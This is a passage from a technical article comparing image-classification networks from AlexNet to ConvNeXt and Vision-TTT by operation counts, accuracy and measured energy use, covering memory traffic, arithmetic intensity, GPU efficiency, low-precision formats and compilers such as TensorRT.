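Deeper in the network, Swin merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one and doubles the length of the list of numbers that describes each patch. The total number of operations in a block's patch-wise layers stays the same, as it does in a ResNet block when the network halves the sides of its grid and doubles its filters.

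Windows helped more with small patches than with ViT's large ones. The medium-sized Swin-B's advantage over ViT-B/16 is mostly in accuracy. Swin-B takes 31 GFLOPs and reaches 83.5% accuracy, while ViT-B/16, trained on the same images with the improved DeiT method, takes 35 GFLOPs and reaches 81.8%.

### What ConvNeXt took back from transformers

By 2021, transformers seemed to be more accurate than convolutional networks that used the same amount of computation. But they also used newer training methods and many small design changes, so it was unclear how much of the advantage came from attention. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) investigated this by modifying a ResNet-50 step by step to make it more like the Swin transformer, without adding attention.

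They began by changing only the training. They trained for 300 passes through the data instead of 90, with a newer optimisation method and more distortion of the training images. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%, with no change in operations per image. Then they changed the design:

1. They moved more of the blocks to the third of the network's four stages, as in Swin (79.4%), and replaced the first layer with one that cuts the image into 4-by-4 patches (79.5%).
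2. They switched to depthwise convolutions and used the saving to widen the network from 64 to 96 channels. This raised accuracy to 80.5% and the count to 10.6 GFLOPs.
3. They adopted the inverted bottleneck, which transformers share with MobileNetV2 (80.6%, 9.2 GFLOPs).
4. They moved the depthwise layer to the start of the block, where there are fewer channels. The count fell to 8.2 GFLOPs and accuracy to 79.9%.
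5. They enlarged the depthwise filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, the size of Swin's windows, which brought accuracy back to 80.6% at almost no cost.
6. They removed some of the simple functions that ResNet applies after its layers, changed the way the network rescales its numbers and put the shrinking of the grid into separate layers (82.0%).

Step 5 enlarges the depthwise filters, which adds few operations because each filter processes only one channel, as in MobileNet. In a block with 384 channels, the 1-by-1 layers take about 1.18 million multiply-adds per position, and enlarging the filters adds about 15,000, or 1.3% of that.

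The resulting model, ConvNeXt-T, needs 9 GFLOPs per image, as many as the smallest Swin model, and exceeds that model's accuracy of 81.3%. It needs about a fifth more operations than the original ResNet-50 and is six percentage points more accurate. Nearly half of that gain came from changes in training alone.

Liu, Mao and colleagues also built versions of ConvNeXt with the plain layout of the original vision transformer. The medium-sized version reached 82.0% accuracy with 34 GFLOPs, compared with 81.8% with 35 for ViT-B. The large versions of both designs reached 82.6% with about 120 GFLOPs. This is fairly good evidence that attention does not by itself provide more accuracy per operation on ImageNet, but it is not conclusive, because the transformer scores came from other teams' training runs, while the ConvNeXt team could tune its own.

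### Fourteen years of models on one scale

In the table below, most figures up to 2021 come from the collection by Desislavov and colleagues. Those for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt come from Liu, Mao and colleagues. For Swin-L's accuracy, the table uses the 87.3% that Liu, Lin and colleagues report instead of the collection's 86.4%. The last row, from 2026, shows Vision-TTT-S, whose operation count grows in proportion to the number of patches.

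| Model | Year | Image side (pixels) | GFLOPs per image | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Extra training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 224 | 1.42 | 56.5 | no |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 224 | 31 | 71.6 | no |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 224 | 3.0 | 69.8 | no |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 224 | 7.6 | 75.3 | no |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 224 | 1.14 | 70.6 | no |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 240 | 1.40 | 79.1 | no |
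| EfficientNet-B7 | 2019 | 600 | 74 | 84.3 | no |
| ViT-B/16 (DeiT training) | 2020 | 224 | 35 | 81.8 | no |
| Swin-L | 2021 | 384 | 208 | 87.3 | yes |
| ViT-G/14 | 2021 | 518 | about 5,270 | 90.5 | yes |
| ConvNeXt-T | 2022 | 224 | 9.0 | 82.1 | no |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2022 | 384 | 358 | 87.8 | yes |
| Vision-TTT-S | 2026 | 224 | 10.6 | 81.8 | no |

The counts are fairly reliable for models that anyone can download and run. *StableTTA* (2026) lists multiply-adds for many of the same networks. When doubled to convert them to operations, its figures for AlexNet, the DenseNets and the EfficientNets are all within 10% of those in the older collection.

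The last column matters because extra training images can raise accuracy without adding operations to a classification. The largest gains are in big transformers. ViT-L/16 takes about 380 GFLOPs at 384 pixels. Trained only on the usual 1.28 million images, it reached 76.5%, less than the much smaller ViT-B/16. With pretraining on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images, it reached 85.2%. Comparing a model trained on extra data with one trained without it therefore overstates how much the additional operations raised accuracy.

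Several newer models are close to AlexNet's operation count. MobileNet, EfficientNet-B1 and a wider version of MobileNetV2 all take between 1.1 and 1.4 GFLOPs, and EfficientNet-B1 is more than 22 points more accurate than AlexNet. ShuffleNet (2017) takes 0.28 GFLOPs, a fifth of AlexNet's count, and is 11 points more accurate than AlexNet.

### The growth among the most accurate models

ViT-G/14's count is about 3,700 times AlexNet's. Spread evenly over nine years, that would be a factor of 2.5 per year, but the actual growth came in two bursts. In the collection by Desislavov and colleagues, the most accurate models at various dates were:

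| Year | Most accurate model | GFLOPs per image | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 1.42 | 56.5 |
| 2014 | VGG-19 | 39 | 72.4 |
| 2015 | Inception V3 | 11 | 78.8 |
| 2016 | Inception-ResNet V2 | 26 | 80.1 |
| 2017 | PNASNet-5 | 50 | 82.9 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 (32×48d) | 306 | 85.4 |
| 2019 | EfficientNet-L2 | 1,040 | 88.4 |
| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | about 5,270 | 90.5 |

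The number of operations per image rose 28-fold from 2012 to 2014. Over the next three years it grew by only about a quarter, while accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points. Model designs from this period introduced bottlenecks, shortcuts and other improvements. From the end of 2017 to mid-2021, the number of operations rose about 100-fold, and accuracy rose by 7.6 points.

A likely reason for the second burst is that researchers began training on far more images, which made much bigger networks worth training. The ResNeXt of 2018 was trained on 940 million Instagram pictures, and the EfficientNet-L2 of 2019 on a Google-owned set of 300 million images. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained transformers of many sizes on up to 3 billion images. The smallest models gained nothing from the additional data, but the largest still improved when the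 number of images rose from 1 billion to 3 billion.

The figure of 5,270 GFLOPs for ViT-G/14 is an estimate, and probably a little low. Published counts exist for images 224 pixels wide (965 GFLOPs) and 384 pixels wide (2,860 GFLOPs), but the model was probably tested at 518 pixels, the size used in the last stage of its training. Desislavov and colleagues scaled the count up in proportion to the number of pixels, but the operations used for attention grow faster than that. Fitting the two-term formula for transformers to the published counts gives about 5,650 GFLOPs at 518 pixels, which is 7% more than their estimate and almost 4,000 times AlexNet's count.

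The choice of final model affects the growth estimate much more. An EfficientNet-L2 with a newer training method reached 90.2% with 1,040 GFLOPs, a fifth of ViT-G/14's count. The two scores differ by a quarter of a point, or about 125 of the 50,000 test images, which is too little to matter to most users. On a version of the test with corrected labels, Zhai and colleagues list EfficientNet-L2 slightly ahead, at 91.02% to 90.81%. If the series ended with EfficientNet-L2, the growth since AlexNet would be about 730-fold instead of 3,700-fold.

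### Models since 2022

The largest vision models continued to grow after 2021. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer with about 12 times as many parameters as ViT-G/14. If it divides a 224-pixel image into 256 patches, as ViT-G/14 does, the rule of two operations per parameter per patch gives roughly 11,000 GFLOPs per image, compared with 965 for ViT-G/14 at the same image size. The team often kept the large network fixed and trained only a small classifier on its features. This reduces the computation needed for training but not for inference, because every new image still passes through the whole network.

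Much of the research on new designs takes place at a far smaller scale. *Vision-TTT* (2026) replaces attention with layers that update a small internal model as they read the patches, so the number of operations grows in proportion to the number of patches. Its three versions take 2.8, 10.6 and 40.6 GFLOPs and reach 77.7%, 81.8% and 82.7% accuracy, according to the comparison in *VisionHOPE* (2026). The networks introduced in *VisionHOPE* are also trained from scratch on the standard ImageNet images. At 224 pixels, Vision-TTT is no improvement on ConvNeXt-T, which reached 82.1% with 9 GFLOPs four years earlier. Replacing attention saves little at this image size because attention accounts for so few of a transformer's operations. It saves more on large images.

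## Why models with equal operation counts use different amounts of energy

ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, both need about 9 GFLOPs per image, but training ConvNeXt-T took three times as much energy in a 2026 experiment. Operation counts don't include the energy a chip uses to fetch data or to stay on while it waits for that data, and both amounts vary greatly between network designs.

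### Moving a number takes more energy than multiplying it

A chip has a little memory close to its arithmetic units and gets all other data from separate memory chips (DRAM). Fetching a number from DRAM takes far more energy than calculating with it. The usual reference is Mark Horowitz's 2014 conference paper, *Computing's energy problem*. *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning* (Yang, Chen and Sze, 2016) cites it for a gap of "orders of magnitude". *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the energy of one DRAM access as 3,556 times that of one addition.

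*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), a newer paper from Google, puts a DRAM access at 1,300 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a 16-bit operation at 0.21, a ratio of about 6,000. The ratio per number is lower because one access delivers several numbers. If an access delivers 64 bits, or four 16-bit numbers, fetching each number takes about 1,500 times as much energy as using it in one operation. Data-centre GPUs have memory stacked beside the processor, which reduces the difference further but doesn't eliminate it.

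Patterson and colleagues conclude that designers should worry more about memory accesses than about FLOPs. An automated search they mention found faster models with 2.4 times as many operations. They also think the gap helps explain why machine learning accounted for 70–80% of Google's FLOPs but only 10–15% of its energy use from 2019 to 2021.

### Operations per byte

Because fetching data from memory takes so much energy, a layer's energy use depends partly on how many operations the chip performs with each number it fetches. Arithmetic intensity measures this as the number of FLOPs a layer performs divided by the bytes it moves to and from memory.

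The layer from the previous section has 512 input channels, 512 output channels and a 14-by-14 grid. Suppose that each number takes 2 bytes, and that the chip reads each input and parameter from DRAM once and writes each output back once. The ordinary 3-by-3 convolution then reads 100,352 inputs and 2,359,296 parameters and writes 100,352 outputs, a total of 5.12 MB. It performs 925 million FLOPs, so its arithmetic intensity is about 181 FLOPs per byte.

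The depthwise version reads and writes just as many inputs and outputs but has only 4,608 parameters and performs only 1.8 million FLOPs. Its intensity is 4.4. In a batch, all images share one reading of the parameters, which changes the figures for the ordinary convolution a lot and those for the depthwise one hardly at all:

| Layer | Million FLOPs per image | MB per image, one image at a time | FLOPs per byte | MB per image, batch of 64 | FLOPs per byte |
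| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary 3-by-3 | 925 | 5.12 | 181 | 0.48 | 1,946 |
| Depthwise 3-by-3 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 4.4 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| 1-by-1 | 103 | 0.93 | 111 | 0.41 | 251 |

MobileNet replaces the layer in the top row with the two below it. This cuts the operations almost ninefold, but with 64 images per batch the pair moves 1.7 times as much data as the ordinary layer, because the chip has to write out the intermediate result and read it back in. At Google's figures, and again assuming 64 bits per access, the ordinary layer would take about 270 microjoules per image and the pair about 150. So a ninefold saving in operations becomes a saving of less than half in energy. (This is a crude model. Good software can sometimes keep the intermediate result on the chip, and a chip with little memory of its own may have to fetch the same number several times.)

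### Drawing power while waiting

Low arithmetic intensity also slows the chip. Every chip has a break-even intensity, which is its peak speed divided by the rate at which it can read memory. *The Energy Efficiency Paradox*, a 2026 preprint on image classifiers, puts this at 35 FLOPs per byte for the RTX 3060, a gaming card. Below that intensity, the arithmetic units wait for data. A layer with an intensity of 4.5 can reach at most 4.5 ÷ 35, or 13%, of the card's peak speed.

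A chip draws some power regardless of activity, so of two networks with equal operation counts, the slower one can use more energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this static power and distinguishes it from dynamic power, which depends on how much the chip computes and how much data it moves. For example, if a chip has 100 W of static power and another 200 W of dynamic power at full load, a network that keeps it fully busy for one second uses 300 J. A network that performs the same operations at a quarter of the speed needs the same 200 J of dynamic energy, but it also uses 400 J of static energy over four seconds, for a total of 600 J. The slower network uses twice as much energy even though its average power, 150 W, is half that of the faster one.

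Depthwise layers are the standard example of slow operations. Qin and colleagues (2018) found that these layers accounted for 3% of the multiply-adds in a MobileNet but 83% of its training time.

Besides waiting for memory, a GPU may have to wait for the CPU to prepare the next picture, or for its next task to start when each task is too small to use the whole GPU. Larger batches help with the second problem. In Chung and colleagues' tests on language models, larger batches raised the power draw but could cut the energy per unit of text by a factor of three to five.

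### SqueezeNet's small size and large energy use

SqueezeNet (2016) matches AlexNet's accuracy with about a fiftieth of the parameters, but Yang, Chen and Sze estimated that it uses 33% more energy per image.

Their estimate is for a battery-powered device with little on-chip memory. For each layer, they counted the multiply-adds and the accesses to each level of memory, from the small buffers beside the arithmetic units out to DRAM. They multiplied each count by the energy per operation or access, extrapolated from measurements of a real chip. The number of accesses depends on the order in which the chip does the work, so they searched for the order that uses the least energy. They also assumed the chip skips any multiplication by zero.

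They expressed the results in units of the energy of one multiply-add, which makes it possible to work out how much of the energy goes into data movement. In the table below, the pruned networks are versions in which many parameters are zero:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | FLOPs after skipping zeros (millions) | Energy (AlexNet = 1) | Energy per multiply-add performed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
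| AlexNet | 61 | 742 | 1.00 | 10.7 |
| SqueezeNet | 1.2 | 902 | 1.33 | 11.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 7.0 | 1,482 | 1.92 | 10.3 |
| AlexNet, pruned to save energy | 5.7 | 112 | 0.27 | 18.9 |
| GoogLeNet, pruned to save energy | 2.4 | 432 | 1.20 | 22.0 |
| SqueezeNet, pruned by an older method | 0.42 | 660 | 1.16 | 14.0 |

When running AlexNet, the device uses 10.7 times as much energy as the multiply-adds alone require. The rest, about 91% of the total, goes into moving data.

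The pruned GoogLeNet performs 35% fewer operations than the pruned SqueezeNet but uses slightly more energy, because it reuses less of the data it fetches. The original SqueezeNet is often cited as proof that operation counts don't reliably predict energy use, but it is better evidence that parameter counts don't. It uses more energy than AlexNet despite having fewer parameters, and most of the extra energy comes from performing 22% more operations.

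Parameter counts are a poor guide to energy use within AlexNet too. Its convolutional layers hold 3.8% of its parameters but use 72.6% of its energy, partly because they move large intermediate results.

The comparison with AlexNet depends on the batch size. Yang, Chen and Sze assumed batches of 44 images for AlexNet and 48 for SqueezeNet, so each time the device reads a parameter, it uses it for dozens of images. If AlexNet handled one image at a time, the device would have to fetch all 61 million parameters for each one. Even if fetching a parameter took only 100 times the energy of a multiply-add, the fetches alone would use as much energy as 6.1 billion multiply-adds, more than SqueezeNet's total of 5.3 billion. SqueezeNet would then almost certainly use less energy.

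Energy use also depends on the chip. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* recommends SqueezeNet for chips with 16 MB of on-chip memory. The model takes up 5 MB, and if the intermediate results of any two consecutive layers fit in the other 11 MB, the chip doesn't need to use DRAM during a classification.

### ShuffleNetV2's four rules

In *ShuffleNet V2*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) looked for design rules that make a network fast at a given number of operations. They built small test networks, changed one feature at a time while holding the operation count nearly constant, and timed each network on a GTX 1080 Ti (a gaming graphics card) and a phone processor.

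1. **Give each layer as many output channels as input channels.** A 1-by-1 layer with M input channels, N output channels and a D-by-D grid performs D² × M × N multiply-adds and moves D² × (M + N) + M × N numbers. For a fixed product M × N, the sum M + N is smallest when M and N are equal. On a 56-by-56 grid, going from 128 channels to 128 moves 0.82 million numbers, and going from 36 to 432 moves 1.48 million, or 1.8 times as many. The lopsided network ran at half the speed on the GPU, which is close to what the formula predicts.
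2. **Don't divide channels into many groups.** In a grouped convolution, each filter processes only some of the channels. This saves operations, and designers usually spend the saving on more channels, which means more data to move. With eight groups and 360 channels instead of one group and 128, traffic rises 2.8-fold.
3. **Use a few large operations instead of many small ones.** A GPU is fast only when it can do a lot of work at once, and it takes a little time to start each operation and wait for it to finish. A block of NASNet-A, a network that a computer search designed, contains 13 separate operations. A ResNet block has two or three.
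4. **Avoid operations that process each number separately.** Examples are adding a shortcut to a layer's output or replacing negative numbers with zero. They contribute almost nothing to the operation count, but the chip still has to read and write all the data. Ma and colleagues put depthwise convolutions in this group as well.

Breaking the rules cost much more speed on the GPU than on the phone, except for the last one:

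| Change, at a nearly constant operation count | Speed lost on the GPU | Speed lost on the phone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 times as many output channels as input channels | 49% | 24% |
| Eight groups instead of one | 74% | 31% |
| Four small parallel operations instead of one | 72% | 13% |
| Keeping shortcuts and the zeroing of negative numbers | 15% | 14% |

These results are for the narrowest networks in each test. With four times as many channels, splitting one operation into four reduced speed on the GPU by 33% instead of 72%, presumably because each piece was large enough to use more of the GPU's capacity.

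The results for the finished network, ShuffleNetV2, support the rules fairly well. At about 1.2 GFLOPs, it ran 58% faster than MobileNetV2 on the GPU, with similar accuracy. The original MobileNet was even faster, but 4.3 points less accurate. Ma and colleagues attribute MobileNet's speed to its simple structure, which follows most of the rules.

All of this concerns speed, but a faster network saves less energy than time if it also makes the chip draw more power. Yarally and colleagues measured energy and found that ShuffleNetV2 used about as much as AlexNet, even though the standard version of ShuffleNetV2 performs only a fifth as many operations. Their figures include the energy the card used while idle, which may explain why energy use did not fall with the operation count. The card's power peaked at 87 W with ShuffleNetV2, even at 128 images per batch, compared with 163 W for DenseNet.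 The low peak is consistent with a network that leaves much of the GPU unused. It could also be partly a measurement error, because a small network finishes a batch so quickly that the sensor may miss the peak.

### ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/32

Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026), in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, trained seven classifiers on the same 10,000 ImageNet pictures. Each went through the pictures 40 times on two P100 cards (Nvidia's data-centre GPU from 2016), with batches of 64 images per card. Dividing energy by time gives the average power:

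| Model | GFLOPs per image | Energy (kWh) | Time (hours) | Average power of both cards (W) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 0.11 | 0.137 | 1.1 | 128 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.43 | 0.287 | 1.6 | 185 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.77 | 0.457 | 2.2 | 209 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 1.14 | 0.611 | 3.0 | 207 |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.73 | 0.833 | 2.8 | 302 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 8.91 | 2.579 | 10.6 | 242 |
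| ViT-B/16 | 33.7 | 3.026 | 9.1 | 333 |

ConvNeXt-T drew 20% less power than ViT-B/32 but ran 3.9 times as long, so it used 3.1 times as much energy. It also ran longer than ViT-B/16, which needs almost four times as many operations.

Cortes and colleagues attribute the gap to ConvNeXt's 7-by-7 depthwise convolutions, which are limited by memory speed, whereas a transformer consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. The designs do differ in this way, but memory traffic can't explain a gap this large. Two P100s, each able to read 732 GB per second, could have moved about 140 GB for each of the 400,000 training images in 10.6 hours, and ConvNeXt-T needs something like 1 GB. Even if the run also included frequent tests on the full validation set, the cards must have been far below their memory-bandwidth limit. More likely, the software for large depthwise convolutions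 makes poor use of such an old card.

The extra energy use is probably smaller on newer hardware. Cortes and colleagues cite a test on an A100 in which ConvNeXt-T trained at about 60% of the speed of a ResNet-50 with a similar operation count. At equal power, ConvNeXt-T would use about 1.7 times as much energy.

The exact figure of 3.1 is uncertain for other reasons too. Each model was run only once, and the experiment measured training, whose backward pass can be slow in ways that classification isn't. EfficientNet-B0's top-5 accuracy of 97%, nearly as good as the 2017 competition winner's, is also oddly high for a network supposedly trained on ten images per class. The network seems to have already learned from far more images, although this shouldn't affect the energy per training step.

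### Lightweight networks, power and energy

MobileNetV3-Small used the least energy of the seven models, but about 13 times as much energy per operation as ViT-B/16. Small networks save energy, but their energy use falls much less than their operation counts do.

*The Energy Efficiency Paradox: Lightweight CNNs Consume More Power than ResNets on Consumer GPUs* refers to power in its title, but its abstract says that models with fewer FLOPs can use more energy than ResNets. The energy claim is more plausible, because a network that keeps the arithmetic units waiting usually draws less power, as ConvNeXt-T did, and uses more energy only if it runs long enough to outweigh that. The preprint's explanation is that lightweight networks fall below 35 FLOPs per byte and so have to wait for memory, which is a reason to expect longer running times, not higher power.

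The experiment covered 15 classifiers on two gaming cards, a GTX 1650 and the newer, more powerful RTX 3060, with batches of 1, 8 and 32 images. Some of its results suggest that memory explains only part of the difference in energy use. When the cards processed one image at a time in PyTorch, a common software library, the weaker GTX 1650 was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as the RTX 3060 for 12 of the 15 models. Something other than the GPU's own speed or memory must have limited those runs, most likely the time the rest of the computer took to hand over each small task. Running the models with a different program made lightweight networks 2.8 times as fast on the GTX 1650, but standard convolutional networks only 1.2 times as fast. At a batch size of 1, then, a lightweight network's measured energy use may depend as much on the software as on the network.

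### Do operation counts predict energy?

There is a dispute about whether operation counts can stand in for energy measurements. In an experiment published in 2020, researchers classified a single image 50,000 times with each of more than 20 networks, including AlexNet, DenseNets, MobileNetV2 and VGGs. The correlation between operations and energy was 0.29 across all the networks, but almost exactly 1 within the VGG family. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.)

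Yang and colleagues, the Oxford group that measured 1,200 models, reached the opposite conclusion. On an A100, energy per image correlated with operations at 0.87, with activations (the intermediate numbers that the layers produce) at 0.90, and with parameters at 0.66. The slightly higher correlation for activations would make sense if memory traffic matters, since the chip has to write and read them. But the difference is small, and networks with more activations usually perform more operations too.

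They attribute the earlier result to its batch size of 1, which leaves a modern GPU mostly unused and so favours large models. Good evidence supports this explanation. In the 2020 experiment, running time had almost no correlation with operation count (−0.07), as happens when starting each layer takes longer than the arithmetic. The VGG networks are an exception, but they fit the explanation because they are large enough to occupy a GPU with one image and all consist of the same kinds of layers. The odd results with single images on the two gaming cards also support it.

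Batch size may not explain all of the difference. The 2020 experiment covered a much narrower range of models, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if the scatter stays the same. A rough calculation on a logarithmic scale suggests that halving the range, from four orders of magnitude to two, would lower a correlation of 0.87 to about 0.66. That is still far above 0.29, so batch size probably accounts for most of the difference. Yang and colleagues ran their models at a batch size of 1 while searching for the best batch size, so they could have settled the question, but they report correlations only for the best batch sizes.

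Even a correlation of 0.87 is of limited use for choosing between two models. Energy use in the study varies by a factor of 10,000 across models. If the models were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, predictions from operation counts could typically be wrong by a factor of 3.7 in either direction and the correlation would still be 0.87. If the correlation is calculated from joules rather than their logarithms, the few largest models dominate it, and doubling the energy of every small model would barely change the result.

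For the seven models on the P100 cards, which include ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/32, the correlation between operations and energy is 0.85, nearly the same as in the Oxford study. Operation counts reliably distinguish a model from one a thousand times larger, and they rank models within one family well. Comparing the energy use of two different designs with similar counts requires measuring both on the chip and at the batch size that will be used.

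## Chips, number formats and software

ResNet-50 needs the same 7.6 GFLOPs per image on any chip, but the energy it uses has fallen since 2012. The rated figures of the GTX 680, a gaming card from 2012, imply 0.48 J per image, and in practice it would have used more. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.0087 J per image for a whole data-centre system, 55 times less. Better chips, shorter number formats and better software all contributed.

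### Operations per joule since 2012

The table shows how many billion operations some Nvidia cards can perform per joule, calculated from peak speed and rated power. The last column gives Desislavov and colleagues' estimate of the efficiency available to image models. The other figures up to the A100 also come from their collection, and the H100's comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

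| Card | Year | Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores | Estimate for image models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTX 580 | 2010 | 6.5 | none | 6.5 |
| GTX 680 | 2012 | 16 | none | 16 |
| GTX 980 | 2014 | 30 | none | 30 |
| GTX 1080 | 2016 | 49 | none | 49 |
| V100 | 2018 | 52 | 417 | 119 |
| T4 | 2018 | 116 | 929 | 312 |
| A100 | 2020 | 49 | 780 | 131 |
| H100 | 2022 | – | 1,400 | – |

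The efficiency of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic tripled from the GTX 680 to the GTX 1080. It then stalled on data-centre cards, and the A100 is slightly less efficient than the V100. Gaming cards did better, with the RTX 3090 of 2020 reaching 102 gigaflops per watt. Most of the later progress came from tensor cores and number formats with fewer bits.

Epoch AI finds that the efficiency of leading chips improves by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which covers machine-learning GPUs more generally, gives a doubling time of three years. Over a decade, efficiency would increase 29-fold at the first rate and tenfold at the second.

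Rated efficiency also depends on the version of a chip. The A100 in the table has a 400 W limit. Yang and colleagues tested a 250 W version, which Nvidia advertises with the same peak speed, so its rated efficiency is 1,248 billion operations per joule instead of 780. Some of that advantage is real, because a chip with a lower power limit runs at a lower voltage and uses less energy per operation. *Performance and Power* (2024) compares the energy that different chips use to train ResNet-50. In that comparison, the plug-in card version of the H100 appeared to be the most efficient Nvidia GPU, but AMD's MI250 was more efficient with large batches.

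Nvidia's newest generation in late 2026 is Vera Rubin. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a system with 72 of its GPUs was 95% faster than the previous generation, the GB300. Koparkar (2026), writing for Nvidia in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, claims a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt for AI agents built on language models. Such agents can gain a lot from faster memory and faster links between GPUs. An image classifier that fits easily on one GPU has less to gain from either, so a tenfold saving per image seems unlikely.

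### Shorter numbers

A computer stores a decimal number as a string of binary digits plus an exponent, as in scientific notation. The standard format uses 32 bits and gives 24 significant binary digits. Shorter formats keep fewer digits. The 8-bit integer format, INT8, has no exponent. It has 256 evenly spaced values, which the software multiplies by a scale factor.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Digit pairs per multiplication | Memory for AlexNet's 61 million parameters |
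| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 24 | 576 | 244 MB |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 11 | 121 | 122 MB |
| 8-bit integer (INT8) | 8 | 64 | 61 MB |
| 8-bit with exponent (FP8) | 4 | 16 | 61 MB |
| 4-bit with exponent (FP4) | 2 | 4 | 31 MB |

Shorter numbers save energy in arithmetic because a multiplier circuit has to combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Its size and energy therefore grow roughly with the square of the number of digits. (The real saving is smaller than the table suggests, since the chip also adds up the products, usually in a longer format.)

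Shorter number formats also save energy in memory traffic. Halving the length of each number halves the data the chip has to move and lets more of the network fit in on-chip memory. In a depthwise convolution, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data, so this saving matters more than the energy saved on multiplication.

Low-precision formats introduce rounding error. If a layer's values lie between −1 and 1, INT8 divides that range into steps of 1/127, or about 0.008. The value 0.3 becomes 0.299, which is close enough. But if a single value in the layer is 10, the steps have to be ten times as wide, and 0.3 becomes 0.315. Formats with an exponent are less affected by such outliers because their steps are narrower near zero.

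For most networks, 16-bit arithmetic causes almost no loss of accuracy if the chip uses 32 bits for the few steps that need them, a combination called mixed precision. Desislavov and colleagues left INT8 (8-bit integer arithmetic) out of their estimates because it often lowers accuracy, which would have made comparisons with published scores unfair.

Tschand and colleagues show that stricter accuracy requirements can lower energy efficiency, using the language model BERT as an example. INT8 kept 99% of the original accuracy. To keep 99.9%, companies at first had to use 16-bit numbers, which roughly halved the work done per joule. Newer chips that support FP8 brought efficiency back to about 85% of the INT8 level. These figures may not carry over to image classifiers, but the same trade-off applies. With a 99% target, ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy can fall by about 0.75 percentage points, which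 means about 380 more errors on the 50,000 validation images.

### Advertised and actual gains

The 16-bit tensor cores in the V100 and T4 are in theory eight times as fast as the chips' ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In the Nvidia test results that Desislavov and colleagues collected, mixed precision made image models only 2.27 times as fast on the V100 and 2.7 times as fast on the T4. On the V100, the gain ranged from 1.6 times for an object detector to 3.3 times for a ResNeXt-101. It also depended on the software, with ResNet-50 becoming 2.7 times as fast in PyTorch but only twice as fast in TensorFlow.

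Tensor cores speed up only the large multiplications. If these take up a share p of the original running time and become eight times as fast, while everything else stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/8)

A speed-up of 2.27 times corresponds to a p of 64%. The other 36% of the running time would limit the speed-up to 2.8 times even if the tensor cores were infinitely fast. This is a simplification, because shorter numbers also speed up steps that are waiting for memory.

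Peak efficiency rose 49-fold from the GTX 680 to the A100, but estimated efficiency for image models rose only about eightfold, or 30% a year.

Nvidia designed the T4 for inference and limited it to 70 W. In the collected tests, it classified 993 images per second with ResNet-50 in TensorFlow, compared with 3,229 for the A100, which is two years newer. If both cards drew their rated power, the T4 used 0.070 J per image and the A100 0.124 J, so the T4 was more efficient for this small network.

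### What a compiler adds

PyTorch normally runs a network one operation at a time, in the order the programmer wrote them. TensorRT, Nvidia's compiler for trained networks, turns the network into a program for one particular GPU. It merges operations and plans where to store intermediate results. It also times several ways of computing each layer and keeps the fastest, and it can switch to number formats with fewer bits.

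Merging operations mainly saves memory traffic. The 512-channel layer from the previous sections moves 0.48 MB per image in a batch of 64. After such a layer, a network typically rescales the results and replaces negative numbers with zero. If the GPU does these as two separate steps, each step reads and writes all the results again and adds 0.40 MB, which brings the total to 1.28 MB, about 2.7 times as much. A compiler can avoid this extra traffic by building the rescaling into the layer's parameters and setting negative numbers to zero before the results leave the chip.

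Yang and colleagues ran their 1,200 models in both PyTorch and TensorRT. TensorRT reduced energy per image by a factor of 3.89 on the A100 and 4.02 on the H100 (geometric means). If the reductions follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they were between 2.5-fold and 6-fold for about two thirds of the models on the A100. The reductions were up to tenfold for models that used the most energy in PyTorch, presumably because their PyTorch versions were inefficient.

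The fourfold saving is larger than a new chip generation typically provides, but some of it may come from using fewer bits per number. Yang and colleagues don't state which number format they used in either setup. If PyTorch used 32-bit numbers and TensorRT used 16-bit ones, merging layers and running them with better programs would account for only part of the saving.

The choice of software also affects comparisons between models. The correlation between the models' energy use on the A100 and on the H100 was 0.98 when both cards ran TensorRT. It was only 0.86 between PyTorch and TensorRT on the same A100. A ranking of models by energy use in PyTorch may therefore be a poor guide for a service that uses a compiler such as TensorRT, even on the same GPU.

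Software can keep improving after a chip's release. NVIDIA (2026) reports that a GB300 system running DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, produced up to 2.7 times as much text per second as it had six months earlier, with the same hardware and power. ResNet-50 has had about a decade of tuning, so it probably has less left to gain.

### Three ways to compute a convolution

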